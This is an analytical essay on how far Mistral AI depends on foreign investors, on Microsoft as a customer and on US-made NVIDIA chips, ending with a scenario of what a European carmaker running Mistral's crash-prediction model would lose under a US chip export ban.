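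Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asks how far the "French champion" still controls its capital, given its investors from the United States, Asia and the Gulf. In May, Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry that foreigners held less than 30% of the company, according to French Tech Journal. If he counted ASML as foreign, less than 19% would remain for all the American funds. That looks low, so he probably meant investors from outside Europe.

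Foreign investors probably still held a minority after the September round. If they had held the full 30% beforehand and bought every new share, the round would have diluted their old holding to 25.7% but raised their total to 40%. If they had instead bought €3 billion of existing shares, all from domestic holders, their total would have reached about 44%. The real figure should be lower because European investors also took part.

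Less is known about voting control. A company can give its founders shares with extra votes, or let an investor with a small stake veto a sale, so percentages of capital do not show who decides. ASML's committee seat gives it some influence over strategy, but its stake alone is too small for it to impose a decision. France's foreign-investment rules offer some protection by requiring investors from outside Europe to get government approval before taking more than 25% of the votes in a company that works on sensitive technology, including AI.

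Capital could become a more serious dependence as Mistral builds. Mensch's estimate of $10 billion a year for a gigawatt comes to $50 billion (about €43 billion) over five years, 14 times what Mistral raised in September. Customers' payments and bank loans can cover much of this amount, but if Mistral also needs a lot of new equity, it may have to either build more slowly or sell larger stakes to foreign investors.

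### Microsoft as a customer

Mistral's largest known order for computing comes from an American company, Microsoft. Under an agreement announced on 21 July 2026, Microsoft will use Mistral's European infrastructure for its own AI development and cloud services. A joint press release carried by AAP calls this a "multibillion dollar commitment". The agreement includes thousands of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin processors, which Mistral is to add to its data centres.

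Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that, besides providing money, Microsoft has added Mistral's Medium 3.5 and document-reading model OCR 4 to Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Medium 3.5 is also in Copilot Studio, which companies use to make their own assistants. Customers that run Microsoft's services in their own data centres can add Mistral's open models, including on systems with no outside connection. The companies also plan to sell together. Microsoft already owns shares in Mistral, but its president, Brad Smith, said it received no new stake in the deal. Microsoft also did not take part in the September funding round.

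Microsoft's order could make up a large part of Mistral's income, though neither company has disclosed its value or length. If it were worth $3 billion over five years, Microsoft would pay $600 million a year. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, expects annual recurring revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2026. If that figure excludes the Microsoft contract, a single American customer would account for nearly two-fifths of the combined total. The contract would also use about 30 megawatts, based on Mensch's estimate of what computing earns, or two-thirds of the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

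Microsoft will have influence when its contract with Mistral comes up for renewal. But its payments also help Mistral build data centres that will stay in Europe if Microsoft leaves. Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, notes that Microsoft presents the arrangement as one option among several and regards it as about capacity and choice as much as sovereignty.

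How much a European manufacturer still relies on foreign companies depends partly on which company it signs with. Dastin describes Azure customers' access to Mistral's French data centres as an alternative to infrastructure under American control, but a client that buys this access through Microsoft still has an American provider subject to the CLOUD Act. Mistral AI warns that even when a client buys directly from it, the European service may involve limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere.

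Mistral's other customers are mostly in Europe, which accounted for about 75% of its sales in May. France alone accounted for about 30%. Bergqvist has since reported growth in Asia and North America. The five organisations that ordered future computing in August are all European, and they committed for about five years with no early exit. They include ASML, which is also an investor, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution, as Stanciuc points out. Such public support makes Mistral less dependent on Microsoft, but it also makes the business look healthier than private demand alone would.

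### Is control of everything except the chips enough?

La Clé Publique makes the defenders' case that technological sovereignty requires a country to keep enough capabilities and alternatives to be able to choose, not to make every transistor. On this view, importing processors is much better than importing them and also renting nearly all computing from foreign hyperscalers. Mistral can decide where a calculation runs and who gets the capacity, and its clients can keep the model weights. Defenders add that nobody in Europe can replace NVIDIA yet, so a company that refused its chips would have worse models.

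The last point is right, but it only explains the dependence, which remains. By La Clé Publique's own definition, Mistral is sovereign over its models, because it can offer its own or another developer's, and is increasingly sovereign over its data centres. But it has no comparable alternative for chips.

Critics reply that a supplier that can withhold chips has power over every layer built on them. The US decision in June to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models made this fear more concrete. A member of the French inquiry into digital dependence said afterwards that the kill switch was no longer a hypothesis, according to the Assemblée nationale. But the suspension involved hosted models, and the US has not cut off chips to France.

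In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Emmi's home country, Austria, but not France or Germany. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Later that month it restricted sales of American chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July, so software can also become a bargaining tool within days.

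A complete US ban on chip exports to Europe would deprive NVIDIA of a large market and might lead Europe to restrict ASML's exports in return. Smaller measures are more likely, such as slow export licences or limits on the newest chips. These would still hurt Mistral, since a six-month delay could leave it with an empty data centre and no income from Microsoft. NVIDIA's shares in Mistral would not help, because NVIDIA has to obey US export law.

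The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Defenders mean the chips Mistral and its clients already have, which would keep working, while critics mean the chips Mistral will need next.

### What a carmaker would lose, and when

Suppose a European carmaker downloads Crashtral after its planned release in January 2027, under a licence that allows commercial use. The carmaker tunes the model on its own crash data and runs it on 50 NVIDIA processors at its own site. A year later, the United States stops all exports of AI chips and related software updates to Europe.

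| Time since the cut-off | What the carmaker loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| First day | New orders, downloads and NVIDIA's technical support | Predict crashes and tune the model |
| First months | Security fixes for NVIDIA's drivers and libraries | Run the same software on machines isolated from the internet |
| First year | American solver licences as they expire, if the ban covers them | Predict crashes, and check them with another solver |
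| One to three years | New Crashtral versions that need newer NVIDIA software | Use the old version, or a new one that Mistral builds for old software |
| Three years and more | Some processors, and the ability to expand | Screen designs a little more slowly |

The carmaker loses almost nothing at first if it has its own copy of the model, has saved the installation files, and uses no NVIDIA product that checks its licence online. A crash model does not need the internet, so it can run on an isolated machine, which can go without security fixes for some time.

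Wear would reduce its capacity slowly. If 5% of the processors fail each year, 43 of the 50 will still work after three years and 39 after five. With 39 processors, screening 5,000 designs would take about six and a half hours, up from five in the earlier example.

Growth is a bigger problem. If the number of designs the engineers screen doubles every year, they will want to test 40,000 after three years, which would take about two days, and 160,000 after five years, which would take almost nine days on the same machines. Competitors in America would have bought faster processors by then.

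The solver could cause trouble much earlier. Many carmakers simulate crashes with the American solver LS-DYNA, and often license such software by the year. If the ban covered engineering software, a carmaker might keep its predictions but lose its usual way of verifying them. It could switch to the open-source solver that produced Crashtral's training data, or to Dassault's Abaqus, but its engineers would first have to rebuild their vehicle models and compare the results with physical tests, which could take many months.

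The ban would affect Mistral sooner than its client. The processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep running, but Mistral would never receive the remaining processors it had promised to Microsoft, and its plan for a gigawatt of capacity would stop. Mistral could keep improving Crashtral on old machines, but the large language models behind its engineering agents would fall further behind.

The carmaker can prepare for much of this cheaply. Mistral's loan comes to about $60,000 per processor, including installation and running costs, so five spares would cost at most $300,000 and replace two years' worth of failed processors. The carmaker could also keep copies of the software, maintain a second solver and test Crashtral on AMD's chips before it had to. Mistral cannot protect itself so cheaply, because its growth depends on buying thousands of new processors every year.
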